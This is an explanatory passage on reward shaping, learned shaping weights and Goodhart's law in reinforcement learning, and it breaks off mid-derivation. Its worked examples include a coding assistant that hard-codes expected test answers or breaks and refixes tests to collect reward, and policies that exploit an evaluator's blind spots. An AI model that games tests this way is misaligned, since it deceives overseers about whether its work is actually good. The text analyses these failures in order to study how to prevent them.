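# Whether learned shaping weights move the proxy problem to the outer objective

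## Cheap rewards, scarce true rewards and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The true reward is the judgment a designer trusts, such as a specialist's verdict on finished work. It is usually slow and expensive to obtain, so designers train mostly on proxy rewards, which are cheaper scores that tend to go along with it. One way to combine the two is to give each proxy reward a shaping weight, a number that sets how much it counts in training. The designer then picks the weights that lead to programs with good true rewards.

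A coding assistant, for example, is a language model that writes patches for a software project. At each step, it chooses an action, such as an edit, based on the state, which is the task description and the current code. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes this policy. The return is the total reward over a session, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count slightly less.

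Two cheap signals are available after every edit: the share of the project's tests that pass and a style score from an automatic checker. A senior engineer also reads perhaps fifty finished patches out of a hundred thousand and accepts or rejects each one. She is the evaluator, and her verdict is the true reward. The designer wants code that works and that colleagues can maintain, and a policy's true value is how well it delivers such code. The engineer measures true value imperfectly. She is stricter on some days than on others, which is noise. If she always overlooks security holes, that is evaluator error, and having her read more patches will not remove it.

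### Reward shaping and its guarantee

Training on the engineer's verdict alone would barely work. A hundred edits may precede one verdict, and the verdict doesn't show which of them helped. Early in training she would reject almost everything, so nearly every patch would get the same reward of zero and the policy would have no signal for how to improve. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated reward design, describes the same trade-off in robotics. A yes-or-no flag for finishing the task matches the designer's intent but can be too sparse to learn from, while a richer reward is easier to optimise but may pull the policy towards the wrong goal.

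Reward shaping is the standard remedy. The designer adds an extra term F to the task reward R and trains the agent on R + F, but still judges it on R. A careless choice of F can ruin the result. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a well-known case from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly. Similarly, if the coding assistant earns a point whenever a failing test starts to pass and loses nothing when a passing test fails, it can keep collecting points by breaking and fixing the same test.

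Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of shaping that rules this out, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and pays the agent for each move from state s to state s' the amount

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Adding such a term does not change which policies are optimal. In the sum of discounted shaping rewards over T steps, the potential of each intermediate state appears twice, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, and the two entries cancel. The sum is therefore γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). With γ below 1 and Φ bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). This constant is the same for every policy starting from s₀, so it does not change their ranking.

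Let Φ be the share of tests that pass and γ be 0.99. If the assistant breaks tests and the share drops from 0.8 to 0.7, it loses 0.107. Fixing them a step later gains it 0.092. The discounted total is about −0.016, exactly the same as doing nothing for two steps.

Ng and colleagues also showed the converse of the theorem, that any other transformation of the reward except rescaling may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other shaping terms can still be harmless in particular environments but, as Bahrpeyma explains, they are not safe under all possible dynamics.

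The guarantee is less useful for the coding assistant than one might hope. A session ends when the assistant submits its patch, and the cancellation then requires a final potential that does not depend on what the assistant did, conventionally zero. The last step therefore cancels any shaping reward from the tests, and a patch that passes every test finishes with the same shaping total as one that fails them all. The tests speed up the search, but only the engineer's verdict determines how the finished patches rank. This holds for any fixed weight the designer puts on the tests, since any multiple of a potential is also a potential. It can hold even if the weight changes during training. Bahrpeyma describes an extension by Devlin and Kudenko (2012), under which the guarantee still holds as long as each move evaluates s with the potential in force when the agent leaves it and s' with the potential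 in force when the agent arrives.

When a designer has only fifty verdicts for a hundred thousand patches, the tests have to substitute for the engineer's judgment on all the patches she never reads. A proxy reward used this way affects which policy is optimal, so the shaping weights influence what the assistant ends up doing as well as how fast it learns.

### Judging a reward by the behaviour it produces

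*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gave this arrangement a general form. It separated the reward function, which the agent learns from, from the fitness function, which the designer uses to judge the agent. An agent with a given reward function produces a history as it interacts with an environment, and the fitness function assigns that history a number. The optimal reward function is the one whose histories have the highest expected fitness over a distribution of environments, and it doesn't have to resemble the fitness function.

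In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every time step on which it was not hungry, and water added nothing. But eating failed whenever the agent was thirsty, and thirst returned with probability 0.1 on each step after a drink. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. Fitness peaked with a penalty of 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1, and only a narrow band around that value helped. Some reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agent drank when it should have been eating.

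The thirst penalty is a proxy reward, and its size is a shaping weight that the search selected based on fitness. This is good evidence that training with a well-chosen weight can beat training on the true objective directly. But the simulator computed fitness without error and as often as the search needed, so the result provides no evidence about cases where judgments are scarce or faulty.

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or time steps, but its performance counts on all of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, took the idea largely from an informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of its authors. In the random version, the rewarded episodes are chosen at random. In the active version, the agent requests the rewards that would teach it the most and tries to make few requests.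 The obvious baseline trains only on the rewarded episodes, which is very slow. A better method would also learn from the unrewarded episodes and train almost as fast as ordinary reinforcement learning.

An important part of learning from scarce true rewards is finding proxies that predict them and learning when those proxies are valid. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a cleaning robot whose true reward is a detailed human inspection. The robot could learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the inspection result quite well, and later that checking for visible dirt is even easier. Visible dirt would stop predicting the result if the robot hid a mess under the rug, so a robot that learned from the inspections would avoid doing that. In 2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, showed that agents could learn Atari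 games and simulated locomotion from people's comparisons of short clips, with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment.

The rug argument assumes a reliable inspector. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption and modelled agents whose observed reward is sometimes wrong because of a sensor fault or a software bug. Such an agent may come to prefer states where the error makes the observed reward high. Ordinary methods did badly in this setting, even under strong simplifying assumptions.

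### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in a discussion of monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this remark as the origin of Goodhart's law. Keith Hoskin later recast the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The familiar version is that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a cleaning robot, which normally uses more bleach when it cleans more but may pour bleach down the drain if it is rewarded for using it. A Goodhart effect is the divergence between a measure and what it stands for that appears once someone optimises the measure.

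Goodhart effects have more than one cause, and the remedies differ. Suppose some of the project's tests are flaky and pass or fail partly by luck. A designer who generates a thousand patches and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to keep a lucky one. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this selection on noise "regressional Goodhart" in a widely used 2018 classification. Another patch might detect the test inputs and return the expected answers without solving the problem, which exploits a systematic flaw in the measure. Rerunning the tests distinguishes the two patches, since the lucky one will probably score lower while the other scores as high as before.

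The mathematics of the noisy case is fairly reassuring. Let the measured score be the true quality X plus independent noise Z, with both normally distributed. Then the expected quality of an item with measured score x is

E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and noise vary equally, a patch that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. A higher score still predicts a better patch, so harder selection never lowers expected quality. However, this depends on the shape of the noise distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and discrepancy and finds that if the discrepancy has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, higher scores go with lower quality among the highest-scoring items.

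Manheim and Garrabrant divide the remaining cases into three types. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the policy into unfamiliar situations where the measure and the goal are no longer correlated as before. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both, so raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent manipulates the measure. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest to deal with, because Bayesian correction shrinks an inflated score towards the average. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

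### Measuring the effect

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect Goodhart's law describes. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest.

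The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one. The gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

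Normally distributed noise cannot produce a curve that turns down. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, and the gap between the early slopes of the proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more data also reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise at a larger scale to test how much the amount of data matters. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and they varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1%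 for growth proportional to M. Five hundred times as many comparisons raise √(log M) by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues also used a simplified model to derive an upper limit on the gain, which implies that a designer should let the policy drift from its starting point only in proportion to log M.

In both experiments the gold model was right by definition. Gao and colleagues pointed out that real labels can also differ from what people want, a second source of overoptimisation that their design could not capture. The experimenters could also consult the gold model easily, so they knew where each curve peaked. The designer of the coding assistant has only the engineer's fifty verdicts to help decide when to stop training, or how much the tests and the style score should count. If the designer chooses the shaping weights by how the trained policy scores on those verdicts, do the verdicts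 become the next measure to fail under optimisation? How much of any failure would come from noise in a small sample, and how much from errors in the engineer's judgment that the chosen weights lead the policy to exploit?

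## How shaping weights are learned from the true reward

Singh and colleagues found their thirst penalty by trying thousands of reward functions one by one. A designer could weight the coding assistant's tests and style score the same way, but each pair of weights would need a complete training run. A weight that varies from state to state has far too many possible settings to try. The designer can instead work out which small change to the weights would raise the true reward, make that change, and repeat. Bahrpeyma traces this approach to Sorg, Singh and Lewis, who in 2010 adjusted the parameters of a reward function by gradient ascent while the agent was learning.

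*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea directly to shaping weights, using a method called BiPaRS (bi-level optimization of parameterized reward shaping). Its networks were tiny by current standards, but later methods keep its structure.

### Two nested maximisations

The designer supplies a proxy reward f, and BiPaRS learns how much of it to use. The agent trains on

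r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + z_φ(s, a) · f(s, a),

where r is the true reward and z_φ is the shaping weight, computed by a small neural network with parameters φ. The weight can differ for every pair of state and action, and it can be negative, which turns a reward into a penalty. With several proxies, z_φ becomes a list with one weight for each. A 2019 method by Fu and colleagues had assumed that every proxy was helpful and had forced the weights to sum to one. Hu and colleagues dropped both restrictions.

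The inner loop looks for the policy parameters θ that maximise the expected total of r̃. The outer loop looks for the φ whose resulting policy collects the most true reward:

maximise over φ: E[r(s, a)] under the policy π_θ,

where θ maximises E[r(s, a) + z_φ(s, a) · f(s, a)].

The first line contains neither z nor f, so a weight counts as good only if the policy trained with it earns a high true reward, no matter how sensible the weight looks.

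Solving the inner problem completely for every candidate φ would take too long, so the algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating the weights. It runs the current policy, updates θ on the shaped reward, runs the updated policy in the original environment to collect true rewards, and then adjusts φ. The policy is still far from the inner maximum when the algorithm first adjusts φ.

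### Approximating the meta-gradient

Adjusting φ requires the meta-gradient, the derivative of the outer objective with respect to the weights. Hu and colleagues proved that it equals

∇_φ J = E[∇_φ log π_θ(s, a) · Q(s, a)],

where J is the expected true reward and Q(s, a) is the true reward the agent can expect to collect after taking action a in state s. For each action, the formula multiplies two things: how much a small change in φ would raise the action's probability, and how much true reward the action leads to. This is the standard policy-gradient theorem with φ in place of θ.

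The first factor is difficult to compute because the policy network does not contain φ, which affects the policy only through training. Hu and colleagues proposed three approximations, each of which leaves out a different part of that effect.

*Explicit mapping* gives the policy network the shaping weights as an extra input. The chain rule then gives the missing derivative as the derivative of the action probabilities with respect to the weight input, multiplied by the derivative of the weight with respect to φ. This takes little computation, because the amount grows only with the number of parameters in the weight function. But the result includes only the effect of changing the current network's input, and omits how a different weight would have changed the network itself during training.

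*Meta-gradient learning* differentiates through the latest policy update. Let g_i be the gradient of log π_θ(s_i, a_i), the direction in parameter space that makes action a_i more likely in state s_i. The inner loop moves the policy from θ to

θ' = θ + α Σ_i g_i · Q̃_i,

where α is the learning rate and Q̃_i is the shaped return that followed action i. Only the weighted proxy rewards inside Q̃_i depend directly on φ, so

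∇_φ θ' ≈ α Σ_i g_i · Σ_t γ^t f_t ∇_φ z_t,

where t runs over the steps after action i. The approximation treats the old parameters θ as a constant, which ignores the effect of the weights on every earlier update.

*Incremental meta-gradient learning* carries a record of that earlier effect forward at each update. This requires second derivatives of the policy, and Hu and colleagues give its computational complexity as cubic in the number of policy parameters. On Humanoid, the task with the largest state, they shrank the policy network and dropped the second-derivative term. Even the full version treats φ as if it had been the same in every round, although it kept changing.

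A small example shows one step of meta-gradient learning. Suppose the coding assistant chooses between a general fix and a patch that hard-codes the expected test answers. The general fix passes 60% of the tests (f = 0.6), because the others check for behaviour that the task requires removing, and the engineer accepts it (r = 1). The hard-coded patch passes every test (f = 1), but she rejects it (r = 0). The policy has one parameter θ and picks the general fix with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At the start θ = 0, so p = 0.5, and g is 0.5 for the general fix and −0.5 for the hard-coded patch. The shaping weight z starts at 1, and both learning rates are 1.

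1. The assistant tries each patch once, and the inner loop sets θ' = 0.5(1 + 0.6z) − 0.5(0 + z) = 0.5 − 0.2z. With z = 1 this is 0.3, so p rises to 0.574.
2. The derivative of θ' with respect to z is −0.2. A larger weight on the tests would have moved the policy less towards the general fix.
3. Under the new policy, the expected true reward is simply p, and its derivative with respect to θ' is p(1 − p), or 0.244.
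4. The meta-gradient is the product, 0.244 × (−0.2) = −0.049, and the outer loop lowers z from 1 to 0.951.

If the assistant faced the same choice repeatedly, the weight would keep falling and eventually turn negative, because the tests always favour the wrong patch here.

For a constant weight, the calculation compares the direction in parameter space in which the proxy pushed the policy with the direction in which the true reward would push it now. The weight rises if the two point broadly the same way and falls if they oppose each other. The designer can estimate the proxy's direction from as much data as she likes, but she needs true rewards to estimate the other.

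### Tests on cartpole and simulated robots

Hu and colleagues first tested BiPaRS on cartpole, where an agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. The true reward was −1 if the episode ended in failure and zero otherwise. An episode lasted at most 200 steps, so 200 was the best possible score. They trained the agent for 1.2 million steps with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and averaged results over 20 runs. They compared BiPaRS with PPO without shaping, with "naive shaping", which adds the proxy at full weight, and with dynamic potential-based advice, which converts any proxy into a changing potential.

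Every shaping method did well with a helpful proxy, which gave a bonus of 0.1 for pushing in the direction that straightens the pole. When the agent had two possible actions, plain PPO levelled off at about 170 steps and the shaping methods came close to 200. When the agent chose the exact force, the differences were small, and the average weight rose from 1.0 to 1.5 with meta-gradient learning and to 1.8 with its incremental version. The weights moved in the right direction, but this wasn't necessary, since naive shaping also did well without changing them.

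A better test used a harmful proxy that penalized the agent 0.1 for straightening the pole. Naive shaping and potential-based advice scored low throughout. In the exact-force version, explicit mapping reached 130 steps and the two meta-gradient methods reached about 180, close to PPO without any shaping. In the two-action version, the meta-gradient methods did better than unshaped PPO. The learned weights were negative, which turned the penalty into a bonus. Hu and colleagues then trained new policies with these weights fixed. The new policies learned faster than those in the first run and ended up better than those trained with plain PPO.

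The third proxy consisted of random numbers between −1 and 1. The best BiPaRS scores were about 170 steps with exact forces and 150 with two actions, higher than those of the other shaping methods. But plain PPO, which doesn't use the proxy, did better, with about 180 and 170.

Hu and colleagues set the weights' learning rate fifty times higher for the harmful and random proxies than for the helpful one, so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. A designer who doesn't yet know whether a proxy is harmful can't choose the rate this way, and so should expect worse results than these.

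Hu and colleagues also replaced the weight function with a single number. With the uniformly helpful proxy and the uniformly harmful one, this single weight learned better and faster than all the other methods, including the three with state-dependent weights. The weight function had to adjust more than 200 parameters to find what was essentially one number. When the proxy was helpful while the pole leaned right and harmful while it leaned left, the state-dependent methods did better than the single weight, because no single weight suits both cases. The extra flexibility therefore helps only if the quality of the proxy varies between states, which a designer often won't know beforehand.

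The second set of experiments used five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Swimmer, Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The true reward was each task's standard score. The proxy rewarded low effort, which conflicts with moving well. It was positive if the average joint torque was below 0.25 and negative if it was above. The weights could range from −1 to 1. Each result averaged 10 runs of 3.2 million steps, or 4.8 million for Walker2d.

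On Hopper, the two meta-gradient methods scored far above all the others, and explicit mapping also beat the comparison methods. Torque fell and then rose, as expected if the agent followed the proxy until the outer loop reduced or reversed the proxy's weight. Torque also rose on Walker2d, but on Swimmer and HalfCheetah it only fell more slowly than with the other methods. Hu and colleagues warned that their scores might be below the best available at the time because the proxy made every task harder. In these experiments, the outer loop did, to a large extent, limit the damage from a bad proxy.

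In all of these experiments, the simulator supplied the exact true reward at every step. Cartpole episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so a run contained at least 6,000 episodes, and the simulator correctly recorded whether the pole had fallen in each one. The coding assistant's designer has fifty judgments from one engineer. BiPaRS shows that the outer loop works when the outer objective is accurate and easy to measure, which is all it was designed to test.

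### Learning more of the reward

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, gave the outer loop more to adjust. Their reward was

r_φ(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · r(s, a) + φ₃(s) · f(s, a).

The true reward now has its own learned weight, and φ₁ is a free term that needn't correspond to any reward the designer wrote. The outer loop also learns the discount factor used in training.

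Gupta and colleagues computed the meta-gradient differently too. They let the inner loop run until the policy stops changing, at which point the average update Δ(θ, φ) is zero. If the weights change slightly, the policy has to shift by just enough to bring the update back to zero. This condition determines the derivative:

dθ/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ · ∂Δ/∂φ.

The formula doesn't require storing or differentiating the training history, and approximating the inverse with a series keeps computation proportional to the number of parameters. But the formula assumes that training has converged and that the inverse exists.

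With this much freedom, many different settings of φ can produce equally good policies. One of them ignores the proxy, which would make learning slow again. Gupta and colleagues therefore subtracted from the outer objective a penalty that grows with the learned discount factor. A low discount factor makes the agent short-sighted, and a short-sighted agent performs well only if the reward identifies good actions almost immediately. The penalty therefore steers the outer loop towards such rewards.

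They tested the method on CartPole with a maximum of 500 steps, and on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and the best scores are close to 1. The proxies rewarded the agent for imitating a good policy, imitating a bad policy or, in the partly helpful case, moving fast.

| How the proxy entered training | Cartpole, helpful proxy | Cartpole, harmful proxy | MountainCar, helpful proxy | MountainCar, partly helpful proxy |
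|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added at full weight | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Converted into a potential difference | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learned weights | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Only the learned weights did well in all four columns. On cartpole with the helpful proxy, they scored about 12 steps lower than simply adding the proxy did.

The results in the potential-based row look reversed, with a failure for the helpful proxy and a perfect score for the harmful one. The guarantee from Ng and colleagues covers only potentials that depend on the state alone, but these proxies also depended on the action. If the agent receives the same bonus b for a good action at two successive steps, the potential difference is γb − b, which is negative, so the conversion penalizes the agent for acting well.

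In a grid world with 100 points for reaching the goal and 50 for each visit to the centre, an agent can learn to keep circling the centre, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent learned to ride in circles. The outer loop learned a weight that penalised the agent for entering the centre. On the HalfCheetah robot, Gupta and colleagues multiplied the penalty for effort by four. The agent that added this penalty directly to its reward stopped making progress, while agents with learned weights still improved.

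### When following the gradient is not enough

Gradient methods find the nearest peak in performance, but performance can have many peaks as the weights vary. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics*, trained about 100 policies for the Walker2d robot with different random weights on its three rewards and found many local peaks in performance.

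Another experiment used a cartpole task with conflicting goals, where the agent had to survive 100 steps while moving as far right as possible. A grid search over fixed weights found a setting that succeeded about half the time. Following the meta-gradient from random starting weights succeeded 30% of the time, averaged over ten runs. A poor starting weight led to a poor policy that almost never earned the task reward, which left the outer loop with hardly any signal. Resetting the weights at random after every five gradient steps raised the success rate to 50%.

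Xie and colleagues turned these resets into a method called MORSE. If performance stops improving, the algorithm may jump to new weights, and a jump is more likely when the success rate is lower. It tends to pick weights unlike those it has already tried, and it restarts the policy after each jump. On 30 artificial landscapes scored from 0 to 1, gradient steps alone averaged 0.66 and MORSE averaged 0.87. The gain came from landscapes with a few narrow spikes, where the score rose from 0.20 to 0.87. On smooth landscapes, gradient steps alone did slightly better, scoring 0.83 against 0.80.

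On eight simulated robot tasks with two to nine rewards each, MORSE beat the gradient-only method and roughly matched weights that experts had tuned by hand. However, the hand-tuned weights had also helped define success on the MuJoCo tasks, where Xie and colleagues set the success thresholds so that a policy trained on those weights would pass more than 90% of the time. MORSE therefore recovered a level of performance that someone already knew how to reach. A new task would have no such policy, so the designer would have to define success some other way.

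Xie and colleagues also found that, without any jumps, the formula for converged policies performed about as well as the older meta-gradient from Hu and colleagues. They suspected that both methods were stuck on the same kind of local peak.

### Language models that write the reward

*Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the weight function with a language model. The system, DERL, has a set of simple checks, such as whether an answer follows the required format, reaches part of the goal or is correct. The language model writes a formula that combines these checks using weights and mathematical operators. A second model trains on the resulting reward and is then tested on a validation set of problems kept out of training. Its score becomes the reward for the model that wrote the formula.

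The system tries several formulas, trains a policy on each, and makes the more successful formulas more likely. Despite the name, it does not differentiate through the second model's training. The method avoids the approximations in BiPaRS because the validation score reflects the whole training run. However, each formula requires a separate training run.

Cheng and colleagues tested DERL on household tasks in a text-based simulator, simulated science experiments and school mathematics. The learned rewards beat both a reward for correct outcomes alone and a plain average of the checks. A program can mark every answer in these tasks, so the validation score was quick to compute and had essentially no evaluator error. Outer rewards would come much more slowly if an engineer had to read each patch.

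*PARL* (2023) treats learning from human feedback as two nested problems. The inner level trains a policy on a reward with adjustable parameters, and the outer level scores that policy for alignment. The formulation makes explicit that the outer level's data depend on the policy, whereas standard methods for nested optimisation assume a fixed source of data. For example, if the designer changes the coding assistant's shaping weights, the assistant writes different patches, and the engineer's verdicts on the old ones no longer describe its current behaviour.

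### Several optimal policies for one set of weights

The nested formulation assumes that each set of weights leads to a single policy. If the designer sets the style score's weight to zero, a policy that writes clear code and one that writes unreadable code are both optimal for the inner loop, provided their code passes every test. But the engineer accepts patches only from the first, so her score for these weights depends on which policy training finds, and the meta-gradient is not well defined.

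Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the policy as whatever their training algorithm converges to. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a bonus for entropy, which is higher the more evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. With this bonus, exactly one policy is optimal for each set of weights. The paper proves that as the bonus shrinks to zero, this policy approaches the one with the most entropy among those that are optimal without it. The proof requires, among other things, that the agent can start in any state.

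This makes the outer problem well posed, but it breaks ties without regard to quality. In the example, the inner loop would converge to whichever mixture of clear and unreadable code is most varied. The designer still needs a weight on style, or some other proxy, to get clear code.

Zeng and colleagues also avoided second derivatives and updated both levels in a single loop. If the entropy bonus shrinks to zero, the number of samples needed grows as ε⁻¹⁰, where ε measures how far the algorithm still is from a point where the outer gradient vanishes. With a fixed bonus, it grows as ε⁻³. Halving ε takes about a thousand times as many samples with a shrinking bonus and eight times as many with a fixed one. But with a fixed bonus the algorithm solves a slightly different problem, and in their experiments it generally found worse solutions to the original one. The experiments were small, using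 a grid world and a small language model trained to write happy tweets. The bounds describe worst cases, but they give little reason to think that a few dozen verdicts would be enough to learn many weights.

### Where the true reward enters

These methods all use the true reward to judge the weights, but they differ in whether the policy also trains on it.

| Method | What the outer loop adjusts | Does the policy train on the true reward? |
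|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Weight of the proxy in each state and action | Yes, at a fixed weight of 1 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Weights of both rewards, a free term and the discount factor | Yes, at a learned weight |
| Xie and colleagues | Weights of the task reward and of each proxy | Yes, at a learned weight |
| Cheng and colleagues | A formula that combines simple checks | Only if the formula includes the check for correct answers |
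| *PARL* and Zeng and colleagues | Parameters of the reward | The formulation doesn't require it |

In BiPaRS, a bad proxy is easy to discard, because setting the shaping weight to zero leaves the agent training on the true reward alone. The experimental results may not fully carry over to a coding assistant that trains only on tests and style, since setting both weights to zero would leave it with no reward. The outer loop can shift weight from one proxy to the other or reverse a sign, but it can't make the assistant train directly on the engineer's verdict. If neither proxy captures security, for example, no setting of the two weights will teach the assistant to write secure code.

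The designer could also add the engineer's fifty verdicts to the inner loop, but with a hundred thousand patches in training, they would rarely affect an update, so in practice her design would still be close to outer-only. The robot experiments by Hu, Gupta, Xie and their colleagues used the true reward in both loops, so their success with harmful proxies is weaker evidence for her case than it first appears.

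### Weights that follow training statistics

Some methods change rewards during training without measuring whether the result is better by an independent standard. Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states, shrink as those states become familiar. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity while training language models on mathematics. One version, meant for cases where the user has stated no preference among the objectives, shifts weight towards those whose gradients contribute most to overall improvement.

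Their other version takes fixed weights from the user and does use a validation set. After each training step, it checks whether the model has reached a combination of accuracy, brevity and clarity that no earlier checkpoint matches or beats on all three. It then multiplies all the rewards in the next step by a factor between 0.5 and 2, with larger factors for larger advances. With GRPO (a common training algorithm for language models) and weights that favoured accuracy, average accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%.

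The validation set here measures the same three objectives that the model trains on, so it can show that the model has become briefer but not that brevity was a poor thing to reward. If the style checker favoured unreadable one-line functions, an algorithm of this kind would still treat a higher style score as an improvement. Lu and colleagues were solving a different problem, how to divide effort between goals the designer already accepts. Such methods can't overfit or exploit a true reward because they don't use one, but they also don't protect against a bad proxy.

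### No guarantee of an unchanged optimum

Bahrpeyma classified 21 methods that add a changing term to the task reward by what drives the change and what has been proved about the method. Six provably leave the optimal policies unchanged, and in all six the shaping term follows the agent's accumulated experience, such as its current estimate of each state's value. Another six choose the shaping by measured performance on the task, and none of these has a proof that the optimal policies stay the same. One has a different formal result, and the other five, including BiPaRS and the method of Gupta and colleagues, have no comparable guarantee.

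Bahrpeyma presents this as a pattern in the reviewed papers, not a theorem. The papers came from following citations, not a systematic search, so a counterexample may exist. Claimed guarantees also need checking. Dynamic potential-based advice, one of the methods compared with BiPaRS, originally came with a proof that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that it can change that policy.

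The two properties are compatible in principle. Instead of an unconstrained reward, an outer loop could learn a potential, or a weight on an existing potential, as long as it followed Devlin and Kudenko's rule for potentials that change during training.

The coding assistant's designer would gain little from this, because her weights must be able to change which policy is optimal. The quality of her final policy therefore depends on how well the outer objective measures true value.

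## The argument that the proxy problem moves to the outer objective

When an outer loop sets the coding assistant's weights by how often the engineer accepts its patches, the designer no longer has to trust the tests or the style checker. She has to trust the verdicts instead, and the outer loop now optimises those. The objection that this only moves the proxy problem has four premises:

1. The outer loop picks the weights whose policy gets the highest measured score, whatever its true value.
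2. For some policies, the measured score differs from the true value.
3. Picking the highest score favours policies that the evaluator overrates.
4. The resulting damage is about as large as the damage from training on a flawed reward directly.

The first premise holds by design. Hu and colleagues, for instance, judge a weight function entirely by the true reward its policy collects. The second premise holds whenever the evaluator can make mistakes. It did not hold in their cartpole experiments, where the simulator detected falls without error, so those experiments could not have revealed the problem.

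The third premise is also right, but it doesn't follow that true value falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains why geometrically. It represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so the expected return is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its reward. Increasing a proxy reward as steeply as possible moves the policy in a straight line until it reaches the limit of the possible frequencies. The policy then moves along that limit in whatever direction still raises the proxy.

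For example, suppose each working feature adds 1 to both the proxy and the true value, while each block of duplicated code adds 1 to the proxy but subtracts 0.5 from the true value. At first the policy adds features and duplication at the same rate, so the true value rises. Once every feature works, only duplication can increase, so the true value falls while the proxy keeps rising.

An outer loop can also improve a policy at first and then make it worse. Early changes to the weights may correct mistakes that the engineer sees clearly, while later changes may exploit what she misses. An outer loop that trains several policies and keeps the highest-scoring one also resembles best-of-n sampling, in which Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern.

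The fourth premise is the weak one. The damage depends on how badly the evaluator misjudges the policies the weights can produce, and these may be a small part of all possible policies.

### How much a wrong choice can cost

Let V(w) be the true value of the policy that results from training with weights w. Its measured score is

M(w) = V(w) + b(w) + e(w).

Here b(w) is evaluator error, the gap that would remain if the engineer judged an unlimited number of patches from this policy. The last term, e(w), is the noise from judging only a few. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample, so both terms can reasonably go in one formula. Only their sum, d(w) = b(w) + e(w), affects which weights the outer loop picks.

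Let w* be the weights with the highest true value and ŵ the weights with the highest measured score. Since M(ŵ) is at least M(w*),

V(ŵ) + d(ŵ) ≥ V(w*) + d(w*),

and rearranging gives

V(w*) − V(ŵ) ≤ d(ŵ) − d(w*) ≤ 2D,

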